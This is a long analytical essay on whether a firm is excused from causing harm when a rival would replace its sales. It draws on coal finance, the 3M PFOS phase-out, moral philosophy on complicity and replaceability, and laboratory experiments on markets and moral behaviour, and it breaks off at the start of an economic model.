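When a coal plant closes, other power stations supply at least some of the missing electricity, and they do less harm per unit. Green and Vallee's working paper estimated that the policies had cut emissions from coal plants by about one gigatonne (a billion tonnes), before counting replacement power. Coal power emits nearly twice as much as the average for all electricity, so they suggested halving that figure to be conservative. Halving it amounts to setting L to 1 and h′ to half of h in the formula, which means that rivals replace every unit but half the harm still disappears. The 2025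 journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatonnes.

Coal was a favourable case because mines and power plants need large loans, and a new lender has to learn a lot about a borrower before lending. The banks that adopted coal policies had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt, so the remaining lenders had a lot of lending to replace. In 2020 the chief financial officer of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, said the company's banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he was calling it "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

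Borrowers did better when fewer banks withdrew. Green and Vallee cite research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that discouraged banks from serving certain controversial industries. The campaign affected only a few banks, and the borrowers they dropped replaced the credit completely.

A policy also achieves nothing if the bank ignores it. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) found no meaningful change after banks promised to limit lending for mountaintop-removal mining, in which companies blast away summits to reach the coal. Green and Vallee attribute this to banks not following their own policies. Jamet studied 111 banks in 31 countries and found that most coal exit strategies were only partial and that banks still lent a lot to coal firms. In *Financed Emissions and Banks' Lending Portfolios*, Allman, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) examined 233 banks and found that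 those with the most energy lending before the Paris agreement later cut the emissions they financed through new loans by about 20%. That figure covers only loans to companies that had no established relationship with the bank, which are presumably the easiest customers to turn away.

### 3M and PFOS

In May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and in stain repellents such as 3M's Scotchgard. PFOS does not break down in the environment and accumulates in people's blood. The US Environmental Protection Agency had begun investigating PFOS and related chemicals the year before and was pressing the company, although 3M said it would have made the same decision anyway. 3M finished the phase-out in 2002.

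Chinese factories replaced only a small part of the production 3M withdrew, although people sometimes say that production simply moved to China. Chinese output of PFOS-based compounds did grow quickly, from less than 50 tonnes in 2004 to more than 200 tonnes in 2006. But before 3M left, world production of the raw material for PFOS had peaked at about 4,500 tonnes a year, and 3M was the largest producer. Even if 3M had made only half of that, 200 tonnes would replace about 9% of what it withdrew. With an L of 0.09, the Chinese factories would have needed to do 11 times as much harm per tonne to cancel the benefit. The comparison is rough because one figure is for a raw material and the other is for finished compounds, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

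3M's exit was not the only cause of the fall. Customers and potential rivals could see that regulators were turning against the chemical, so they had less reason to invest in it than if 3M had left an unregulated market. Measuring PFOS alone also misses any harm from substitutes. After eight large companies agreed in 2006 to phase out a related chemical, PFOA, researchers began to find more of a shorter-chain relative in water and air. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* attributes the increase to manufacturers switching products. In such cases, the firm that stops making one chemical may itself sell a harmful substitute.

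Governments restricted PFOS under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, in 2009. One estimate put China's industrial releases at about 70 tonnes in 2010. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method, estimates that Chinese emissions then fell from 49 tonnes in 2016 to 5.2 tonnes in 2021. Metal plating and firefighting foam accounted for most of the drop, which coincided with Chinese restrictions and changes in technology. The researchers did not try to separate the effects of the two. Still, the timing suggests that 3M's exit left a smaller problem that regulation later reduced further.

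### What a seller can do

The most direct options are to close the plant or to keep it and clean it up. Closing it means giving up the sale price, which helps explain why companies under pressure prefer to sell. In the bank study, coal plant closures accounted for much of the fall in emissions, which is some evidence that closures work, but lenders forced those closures by withholding money. Rivals could still expand after a voluntary closure, and if L is high and the rivals are much dirtier, the owner would do better to keep the plant and run it carefully.

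A company that does sell can attach conditions. Malek and colleagues recommend that sellers require buyers to disclose their emissions, limit flaring and plug old wells. The Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres' *First climate guidance developed for oil and gas merger and acquisition transactions* (2023) turned such ideas into principles for dealmakers. These conditions make the asset less attractive, so a seller who insists on them should expect a lower price. The seller may have some means of enforcing them, because Duchin and colleagues found that buyers of polluting plants often already had supply contracts or joint ventures with the seller, or formed them afterwards. A seller that still buys from its old plant can make its orders depend on how the new owner runs it.

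The third possibility is to keep the seller liable for the damage. At present a sale seems to remove much of that burden. After a company sold a polluting plant, its chance of facing an enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency fell by roughly 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7%. A seller that still had to pay for later spills would have a reason to look for a careful buyer, and would gain less from selling. Seller liability matters most if buyers are too poor to pay for damage themselves, but that was not usual in the American sample, where buyers were less likely to default than sellers, according to the earlier draft by Duchin and colleagues.

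The evidence that conditions of sale or continued liability reduce pollution is weak. The recommendations rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on cases where sales without such terms went badly. A better test would compare plants sold with binding conditions to similar plants sold without them over several years. It would also need to check whether the conditions still apply after the buyer resells the plant.

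## Whether certain replacement excuses the supplier

Suppose that L really is 1 and that the rival's units do exactly as much harm as the firm's own. Refusing to sell then spares nobody, and the replacement excuse looks strong. Set out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm will happen whatever I do.
2. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse.
3. So it is not wrong for me to supply.

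The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out that the argument would also excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone else will always be willing to do the work. He still thought the argument was hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences.

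### Is the harm really certain?

A firm can seldom be sure that a rival will step in. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival replaces the whole sale and a 10% chance that nobody does. If the product would injure 1,000 people, refusing spares 100 of them on average, even though it will most likely spare none. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about jobs in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). He writes that when someone turns down a skilled position, the employer often has no suitable substitute and leaves the position empty.

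Replacement can also affect other jobs and projects. As Todd (2012) described in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, the person who fills a vacancy leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. A rival that takes over a refused contract may likewise have to pull engineers off another project, which could be good or bad depending on the project.

Some firms argue instead that their own contribution is too small to matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories whose smoke spreads so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. The combined smoke makes people ill, yet each owner can say that one molecule more or less changes nothing. Kagan replies that if illness starts at some threshold, one molecule must be the one that crosses it. If n acts together do harm B, and each is equally likely to be the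 trigger, each has an expected harm of B/n. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase leads the butcher to order one more chicken.

The weak point is the assumption that every act is equally likely to be the trigger. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. For one purchase to lead to one extra shirt on average, the buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being customer number 18,001, and the real chance is far smaller. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack, so one person's decision has almost no expected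 effect.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in a blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that the strongest arguments of this kind prove less than they seem to. If the slack is so large that one person has no reason to hold back, a group of people in the same position may have no reason to either.

Kagan and Budolfson mostly discuss buyers, and the slack has different effects when a seller withdraws. A rival with unsold stock can serve the refused customer immediately, which supports premise 1. But Budolfson also argues that cattle ranchers barely respond to tiny price changes. If a firm's rivals are equally unresponsive, they won't expand to replace its sales, and premise 1 is false.

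Another problem with Premise 1 is that it can be true of each supplier individually but false of them as a group. Suppose any of three equal firms could make a sale. Each can truthfully say that another would sell if it refused, but if all three refused, the harm would not happen. Each firm's excuse therefore depends on the others being willing to do what it is excusing.

This circularity doesn't make any firm's prediction wrong, and a firm that refuses alone still changes nothing. But a firm that could persuade the other two to refuse can't treat their sales as fixed. On Parfit's account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone who chose the best act available to him may still have failed to do what he ought, if he could have persuaded a group he was part of to do something better.

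The obvious reply, "what if everyone did that?", is a weaker objection to the excuse. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, notes that the answer depends on how one describes "that". If it means "supplying when an equally able rival would otherwise do so", the answer again depends on the consequences of a single sale. Leaving out what rivals would do can be dangerous. For example, a country that asked only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

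### Can an act be wrong if it makes nothing worse?

Premise 2 is false as it stands. In one of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made things worse, given the other, so premise 2 would excuse both killers. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

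Glover gives an example of harm done in small pieces. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go without lunch. Glover holds that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the damage, which is equal to one whole lunch. This answers a firm that says its share of some pollution is too small to count.

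But neither example quite fits the replacement excuse. Both gunmen fire and all the bandits steal, whereas a rival that would have made the sale has not yet done anything. The examples show that premise 2 is too simple, but they don't show that a replaceable supplier acts wrongly.

In his 1973 argument against utilitarianism, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If George declines, someone far more zealous will take the job and advance the weapons much further, so his refusal would make things worse. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the job would violate his deepest commitments.

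Williams didn't think such reasons were always decisive. In his other famous example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, and objected only that utilitarians find the answer too obvious.

Glover was unconvinced by the appeal to integrity. He compared George's discomfort to that of an atheist, brought up to attend church, who feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. A strong feeling that something is wrong may be left over from a rule one no longer accepts. He also thought that others can suffer when people refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, as the captives would if Jim refused. This second criticism is weak when the rival is exactly as harmful, because the firm's refusal then leaves the victims no worse off and the firm loses only its profit.

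Glover's own answer was to consider the side effects of the choice. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do more useful research instead, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admitted that side effects can also favour taking the job, so an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

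Some theories of complicity hold that a person who helps a wrongdoer is complicit only if the help benefits the wrongdoer or makes the wrong more likely. Budolfson points out that these theories excuse people whose help makes no difference. Other theories hold that knowingly taking part is enough. Criminal law is closer to the second view, since a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. Budolfson himself accepts that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered just as much without the extra attacker.

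### MacAskill's limits on the excuse

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, the philosopher who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, defends taking some harmful jobs. He imagines a graduate who could become a petrochemical engineer and give much of her salary to charity. If she declines, someone else will do the same engineering. As long as she causes no more carbon emissions than that person would, taking the job makes nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people, if they understood the situation, would ask her to take it.

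The argument is harder to make when a job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades from the person she replaced, so some people suffer who otherwise would not have. In such cases, MacAskill requires that she doesn't intend the harm, and that she either does less of it than her replacement would have or does far more good with the money she earns. He also excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing, guarding a concentration camp and child trafficking. He puts arms manufacture in a milder category, "morally controversial" work.

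MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the proceeds to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks any objection to working for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler acted well. The example is persuasive, but few suppliers resemble Schindler. MacAskill's argument depends on what people do with the job or the money, so it doesn't automatically excuse a company that sells a harmful product and pays the profit to its shareholders.

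In 2015, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple" view of replaceability and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill (2017) concluded that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

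### A surveillance tool that a rival will sell tomorrow

A police agency asks a firm for software that breaks into phones. The firm knows that the agency will use the software against journalists, and that a rival will sell the agency an identical tool tomorrow at the same price.

If only expected consequences count, refusing just delays the harm by one day. That could matter a great deal to a source who is about to leave the country, but usually very little. A consequentialist would then allow the sale, and might even recommend it if the profit did some good. But much depends on how certain the firm is that the rival will replace it. Even a 5% chance that the rival will fail to get an export licence could outweigh the profit, given what the journalists stand to lose. Glover would also ask what the firm's engineers could build instead, and whether a public refusal would embarrass anyone.

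Under Parfit's principle, the group that together harms someone is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The agency could prevent this harm alone by dropping its plan, so the definition, read literally, picks out the agency and oddly omits the replaceable supplier. Parfit designed the principle for people who cause a harm side by side, and it doesn't fit well when one party equips another.

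If complicity requires making a difference, the firm is barely complicit, since the agency gets the same tool either way. The other theory holds that knowingly taking part is enough, which makes the sale wrong, and the firm's involvement will probably deepen as it trains the agency's staff and updates the software. This second theory seems to fit the case better, because the firm would be choosing to equip an agency whose purpose it knows. Refusing won't protect the journalists, since the rival is ready to sell, but a firm that makes the sale would still be helping to harm them.

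Williams's argument is about people, and unlike George, a company has no deepest commitments of its own. The argument could still give an engineer or a director who opposes such surveillance a strong reason to refuse, and refusing would leave no victim worse off. MacAskill's first condition is met, since the same journalists suffer whoever sells. MacAskill could therefore accept the sale if the money did enough good, unless he considered hacking journalists' phones reprehensible.

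### What the firm should do

| View | Advice to a firm that expects a rival to replace it |
|---|---|
| **Expected consequences** (Kagan, Budolfson) | Estimate the chance that refusing prevents or delays the harm, using what you know about this market. Sell only if the expected benefits are greater. |
| **Side effects** (Glover) | Do the same, but include the other work your staff could do and the influence of a refusal. |
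| **Harms done together** (Parfit) | Don't join other firms in causing a harm just because your own part changes nothing. If you could persuade them to stop, try. |
| **Integrity** (Williams) | Give serious weight to your people's deepest commitments, though a large enough benefit to the victims can outweigh them. |
| **Complicity as taking part** | Refuse to equip a customer for a serious wrong, even if someone else will. |
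| **Replaceability with limits** (MacAskill) | Sell only if you do no more harm than the rival and put the money to good use, or if the good far outweighs any extra harm. Never do reprehensible work. |

A firm may also argue that it should make the sale because it would do so more responsibly than a rival, as Roger Carr suggested about British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The rival is then no longer an equivalent replacement, and the firm's sale reduces harm only if the rival's would cause more harm per unit.

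The firm therefore needs evidence about both itself and the rival. To show that its own safeguards work, it could point to agencies it cut off after abuses and what they could still do afterwards. To show that the rival is worse, it would have to compare its customers with similar agencies that bought from the rival. A written human rights policy is weak evidence, since the banks ignored their own promises about mountaintop mining. The firm also profits from believing it is the more careful supplier, so someone outside the company should check that claim, and the firm should decide beforehand which findings would make it stop selling.

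## Experiments on markets, morals and the replacement excuse

People may act on the replacement excuse whether or not it is sound. Experiments can show how often they do, because the experimenter can change whether anyone can step in for a person who refuses, and keep everything else the same. Nobody can do this with real arms makers or tobacco shops. In most of the experiments, participants can take money, but a third party suffers if they do, typically because the researchers then withhold a donation to charity.

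### Ten euros or a mouse

The debate started with an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which the third party was a mouse. They told participants that each of them controlled the fate of one mouse, and showed them a video of a mouse dying in gas. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. A third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers (Legal Planet, *On our reading list*, 2013).

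Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the pairs, 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less, and in the larger market 76% did. The price in the larger market also dropped to about 5 euros. With goods that raised no moral issue, people behaved much the same alone and in a market. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, so the experiment saved some of them.)

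In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk and Szech partly blamed the replacement excuse. In a market with many traders, people can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But their figures give this explanation little support. Most of the increase had already appeared in pairs, where either person could save the mouse by refusing. Adding 14 traders raised the share by only four points.

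### Falling prices and repeated chances

Falk and Szech also saw the falling price as a sign of moral decay. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (2019), Sutter, Huber and colleagues tested that interpretation with 640 students in Innsbruck, who traded in groups of ten. In half of the markets, a trade split 21.40 euros between buyer and seller. In the other half, it also cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, for measles vaccine.

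With six sellers and four buyers, the price fell by about 50 cents a round even when the trades harmed nobody, because sellers undercut each other. When the trades caused harm, the price fell only about half as fast. Falk and Szech's market also had two more sellers than buyers, so the falling price there probably reflected bargaining power.

Moral concern showed up in the number of trades instead. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, people made 98% of the possible trades when these were harmless and 67% when they cancelled donations. With six buyers and four sellers, they still made 93% of the harmful trades. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the people who refused were replaceable. A refusal on the side with fewer traders reduced the number of trades by about one, while a refusal on the crowded side hardly changed it because another trader was waiting. The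 replaceability claim was therefore roughly true only for the crowded side.

More seriously, people who decided alone in the mouse experiment did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted a trader as willing to kill if he accepted 10 euros or less in any round. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) therefore varied the setting and the number of rounds separately. Their Zurich experiment had 604 participants, 404 of whom chose between splitting 20 Swiss francs with a partner and having the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

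| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in a pair** | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right figures reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly, but most of it comes from the number of rounds. With the number of rounds held constant, bargaining made no significant difference. Bartling and colleagues concluded that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's showed that markets erode moral values.

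Part of the effect of repetition comes from how people are counted, since someone with ten chances to give in is more likely to do so at least once. About 60% of the people who decided alone ten times changed the price they would accept. Of these people, 89% would have let the donation go for 10 francs or less in their most selfish round, but only 42% in their most generous one. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may have made people feel entitled to behave badly in another. When they classified everyone by a typical round, the share who would accept 10 francs or less was still 57% after ten rounds, well above the 41% for a single decision.

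Their result has two limits. With only about 100 people in each group, they could easily have missed a market effect of ten percentage points. A pair bargaining over a fixed sum also has no competitors, so neither person can be replaced or lose business to someone less scrupulous. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that bargaining by itself corrupts people, but it doesn't test the replacement excuse or the erosion claim.

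### When one person is enough to cause the harm

A person is pivotal if his choice decides whether an outcome happens. Someone who alone decides whether a mouse lives is pivotal, but a supplier is not if a rival would make the same sale. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the effect of this difference outside a market. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone chose privately and at the same time between 10 euros and nothing. If anyone took the money, all eight mice died.

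In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of 124 people who each decided alone about a single mouse (p = 0.04). At least one person in every group took the money, so no mouse survived. The comparison group has the same size and result as the one in *Morals and Markets*, so the two studies probably share it and are not fully independent.

The researchers explain the increase with a simple calculation. Suppose someone would normally need at least 40 euros to accept the deaths of the eight mice. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, his own refusal is worth a tenth of that to him, or 4 euros, so he takes the 10 euros instead. His choice makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will save the mice. If others foresee this, they have less reason to refuse as well, and people who would all have spared the mice on their own may end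 up taking the money.

Consistent with this account, participants who thought their choice was less likely to decide the outcome took the money more often. The researchers asked about beliefs only after the choice, so some people may have been justifying what they had just done. But in a second experiment, about donations to a children's cancer charity, observers with nothing at stake made similar predictions.

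Participants greatly overestimated their influence. If each of the other seven has a 58.6% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1 in 500, but half of the participants put it above 10%. More of them might have taken the money if they had known the real chance. When people in the charity experiment made the choice a second time, selfish choices became more common in the groups, but not among those deciding alone. In a version where people chose one after another, almost nobody refused after learning that someone had already taken the money.

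Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the participants in the mouse groups would have turned down the money no matter what they expected the others to do, like the pacifist machine-shop owner who would refuse weapons work however many rivals she had.

### Markets where any trader can replace the others

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, studied replacement in an experimental market. They argued that earlier experiments had understated the problem by letting each person trade only once per round. Under that rule, an unscrupulous trader can't make the trades that others turn down.

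In their markets in Amsterdam, five buyers and five sellers traded over four rounds, and each trade cancelled a 1.50 euro donation to UNICEF for vaccine. The first trades in a round gave the buyer and seller 3.80 euros to share, but the amount shrank as trading went on, to 20 cents for the last trades, or about 10 cents each. The researchers compared three rules, with 100 people under each.

| | Limit per trader | Share of possible trades made | People who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
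|---|---|---|---|
| **One trade each** | 1 of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| **Three trades each** | 3 of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| **No limit** | 15 of 15 | 99.0% | 83% |

Letting people trade three times instead of once made little difference. Removing the limit brought trading almost exactly to the level economists would predict if nobody cared about the vaccines. The last column exaggerates the contrast, because people who had used up their allowance couldn't attempt the final trades. But when participants decided alone, only 9% were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents.

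Ziegler and colleagues also found that trading itself made people less scrupulous, even when nobody was replaceable. Over four rounds, 89% of the people in the one-trade market cancelled a donation for 1.50 euros or less, compared with 59% of those who made decisions alone. This conflicts with the Zurich result, because both groups had the same number of rounds. The difference may be due to the Amsterdam market having ten traders instead of two. The effect of removing the one-trade limit is much clearer than the effect of trading itself.

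Removing the limit could increase trading in two ways. One is the replacement excuse. The other is what the researchers call market selection, in which the least moral traders determine how much the whole market trades. Suppose four of the five sellers refuse to make the 20-cent trades and the fifth has no scruples. If each seller can trade only three times, the fifth soon reaches his limit, and the others' refusals reduce the total. Without a limit, he can make every remaining trade himself if he finds a willing buyer, so the other four no longer affect the total even if they are as scrupulous as before.

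To separate the two, the researchers ran more markets without a limit and grouped people by how much they had valued the donations when deciding alone. Some groups contained only people with moderate scruples, who knew that the others were like them. Other groups mixed the most and the least scrupulous. If selection explained the result, the moderate groups should have traded less, but they made 99.8% of the possible trades and the mixed groups made 100%. In the original markets without a limit, 72% of the more scrupulous half also tried to make the 20-cent trades, so the result was not due only to a few unscrupulous traders.

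This shows that market selection was unnecessary for the collapse, but not that selection is weak. Trading was already close to its maximum, so selection could add almost nothing. Selection could matter more in an industry where most owners reject the replacement excuse, because a few who accept it could still supply the whole market.

The researchers also tried to change people's beliefs about how many others would try to trade. Before one of the later trades, they showed some groups figures from an earlier session in which many people had tried to trade, and showed other groups figures from a session in which nobody had. People who saw the high figures expected about seven of the other nine to try to trade, while those who saw the low figures expected fewer than four. Among those who had to move first, people who had seen the high figures were 26 percentage points more likely to try to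 trade.

That result is good evidence that expecting others to trade makes people trade, but the reason may be that people copy what they think is normal, rather than the replacement excuse. Ziegler and colleagues asked some participants how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. The answers did not predict behaviour in the way the replacement excuse would suggest, though the researchers suspect the question was too hard. Imitation alone less easily explains why trading jumped when the limit was removed, since nothing else about the market had changed.

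### Can a social norm limit the excuse?

Most of the Amsterdam traders knew that others disapproved of what they were doing. Of 1,022 participants across the treatments, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take 1 euro instead of donating 1.50, and one wrote afterwards, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow." People disapproved about equally whichever market they had traded in, but how often they acted on their disapproval varied by market.

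This seems to contradict Bartling and Özdemir (2023), who tested the replacement excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*. They found that people did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more willing to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

One possible explanation is that people use the excuse to break mild norms but not strong ones. On average, participants in Amsterdam rated cancelling a donation as only "somewhat" inappropriate. In the leprosy experiment, about half of the people asked thought that most others would call taking the money "very" inappropriate. The setting may also matter. In Amsterdam, people watched each other trade over several rounds, and each completed trade was a reminder that refusing had not worked. The evidence fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require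 an experiment that varied the strength of the norm and the type of market separately.

Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, show that watching others can also strengthen restraint. They ran online markets of about 600 people each, in which every trade cost UNICEF 18 euros. In the ordinary version, 39% of people entered the market. In another version, people could also promise to stay out if a certain share of the others stayed out too. About 23% chose this option, 52% stayed out unconditionally and 24% entered regardless. Many of the conditions were met, and only 25% entered. The people who made conditional promises could have moved the market toward more trade or less, and would have entered if fewer others had stayed out.

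The most recent of these experiments tested whether the excuse persuades people. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports a survey of 2,369 people in Germany about three purchases. One was a trip from Munich to Paris, by plane for 85 euros or by train for 110 euros with far lower emissions. Some participants also read that the plane would fly anyway and that if they didn't take the flight, "someone else might take it instead." Others read that the seat might stay empty, which the researchers call the waste excuse.

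Compared with people who read nothing extra, those given the replacement excuse were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight. The excuse had a similar but less certain effect on choosing an ordinary cotton T-shirt over an organic one, and no significant effect on choosing apples from New Zealand over German ones. The waste excuse had a larger effect for all three products, raising the share who chose the flight by 12.1 percentage points.

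Neither excuse was true of the choices' real consequences. The researchers selected one in five participants at random and carried out one choice from each, paying them the price difference if they had chosen the dirtier product and funding a cut in emissions if they had chosen the cleaner one. Nobody else could take a participant's place, so each choice carried out determined the outcome. The excuse changed some choices anyway, which suggests that people don't need to calculate that they are replaceable and may only need to hear it.

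Danzer and Holzmann expected excuses to work partly by making selfish choices seem more acceptable. The replacement excuse did this for the T-shirt and the apples, but not detectably for the flight, even though it affected behaviour most clearly there. The flight result resembles the Amsterdam one, in which people kept disapproving of the trades they made.

### Adding sellers, and adding designs

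Few of these experiments test the erosion claim directly, by adding rivals to a market and watching whether sellers become less careful. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) comes closer, with a laboratory market where sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that didn't. About 45% of the products sold in Switzerland were harmless, and increasing competition between sellers changed little. Consumers there chose the harmless product about 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding alone, though the difference was not consistently significant. Participants in China bought the harmful product more often than those in Switzerland.

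Relying on any one of these designs is risky, as Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, chose 45 of the 95 designs at random, and ran them online with 18,123 people. Participants were also assigned to designs at random, so differences between the results could not come from different kinds of people.

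On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the non-competitive condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. The true effects varied by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single experiment. With about 400 people per design, that is roughly 0.16 standard deviations, almost twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single laboratory result in either direction is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, and that includes the results with mice and vaccines. The replacement excuse has somewhat better support because several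 different designs gave results in the same direction, though Bartling and Özdemir found that it doesn't always work.

### From participants to companies

Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and the average age in Amsterdam was 21. Riehm and colleagues recruited people from the general population for their online markets in Germany, and only a third of them were willing to trade at all. Students may be less scrupulous than other adults, but the stakes and the number of rounds also differed between the experiments, so this comparison is weak evidence. Among the Germans, women and older people were more likely to refuse. Company boards tend to be older than the population, which would make refusal more likely, but also more male, which would make it less likely.

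The larger difference is that a participant who refuses goes home with a little less money, while a company that refuses may lose customers for good or go bankrupt. Shleifer's argument depends on that pressure, so an experiment in which nobody can go out of business cannot test it. Managers are also spending shareholders' money and can tell themselves that they owe it to the shareholders to make the sale, an excuse that participants don't have. On the other hand, managers may personally gain very little from the sale. The laboratory also lacks courts, journalists and returning customers, and some of these would make firms more careful.

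How easily people can be replaced also varies more outside the laboratory. In the Amsterdam market without a limit, anyone could take over all the trading within seconds and at no extra cost. Fuel resale and cigarette retailing are fairly close to this, while oil production is more like the market with a limit. If companies respond as the participants did, fuel traders should be more tempted by the excuse than oil producers. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a policy of limiting how much each trader can sell, so that a refusal again reduces total sales. They also doubt that removing one bad firm helps if others can take its place.

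The experiments apply most directly to individuals inside a company, who can also be replaced. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but that this didn't excuse what he had done.

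## What economic theory predicts about competition and ethical standards

A company that loses customers because of its scruples can win some back by charging less. Dewatripont and Tirole's case against the erosion claim relies on this option. In their model, a firm that is free to set its own price keeps the same ethical standards however fierce competition becomes. This "irrelevance result" conflicts with Shleifer's prediction that competition makes owners less willing to pay for ethical behaviour. The result has exceptions, and critics mostly disagree with Dewatripont and Tirole about how much those exceptions matter.

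### Why demand drops out

Each firm in the model chooses a price, p, and an ethical level, a. The ethical level could be how strictly a doctor prescribes opioids or how thoroughly a factory filters its smoke. The firm's best choice depends on four other quantities:

- W(a) is the good that the ethical level does for society per unit sold, measured in money.
- α (alpha) is the weight the owner gives to that good. At 0 she cares only about profit, and at 1 she values a euro of prevented harm as much as a euro of profit.
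- c(a) is the cost of producing one unit.
- φ(a) (phi) is how much customers dislike the ethical level, also in money. It rises with a if they want a lax supplier and falls with a if they want an ethical one.

W′(a), c′(a) and φ′(a) are the rates at which these quantities change as a rises.

Customers compare firms by their net price, p + φ(a). If patients would pay 10 euros to avoid a strict doctor, a strict doctor who charges 50 competes like a lax one who charges 60. Write P for the net price and D(P) for the number of units the firm sells at that net price. The firm's actual price is then P − φ(a), and an owner who cares about her own company's harm wants to maximise

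[P − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] × D(P)

Suppose she raises a slightly and cuts her price by just enough to leave P unchanged. Customers find the new offer exactly as attractive as the old one, so D(P) stays the same and only the part in brackets changes. She should keep raising a until the extra good, as she values it, equals the extra production cost plus the price cut:

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Demand does not appear in this condition. Competition affects demand through how many customers a firm has and how readily they leave, so it changes the firm's price but not its ethical level. The same condition holds for an owner who cares about total harm, because rivals' sales also stay the same as long as every net price does.

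### An example with numbers

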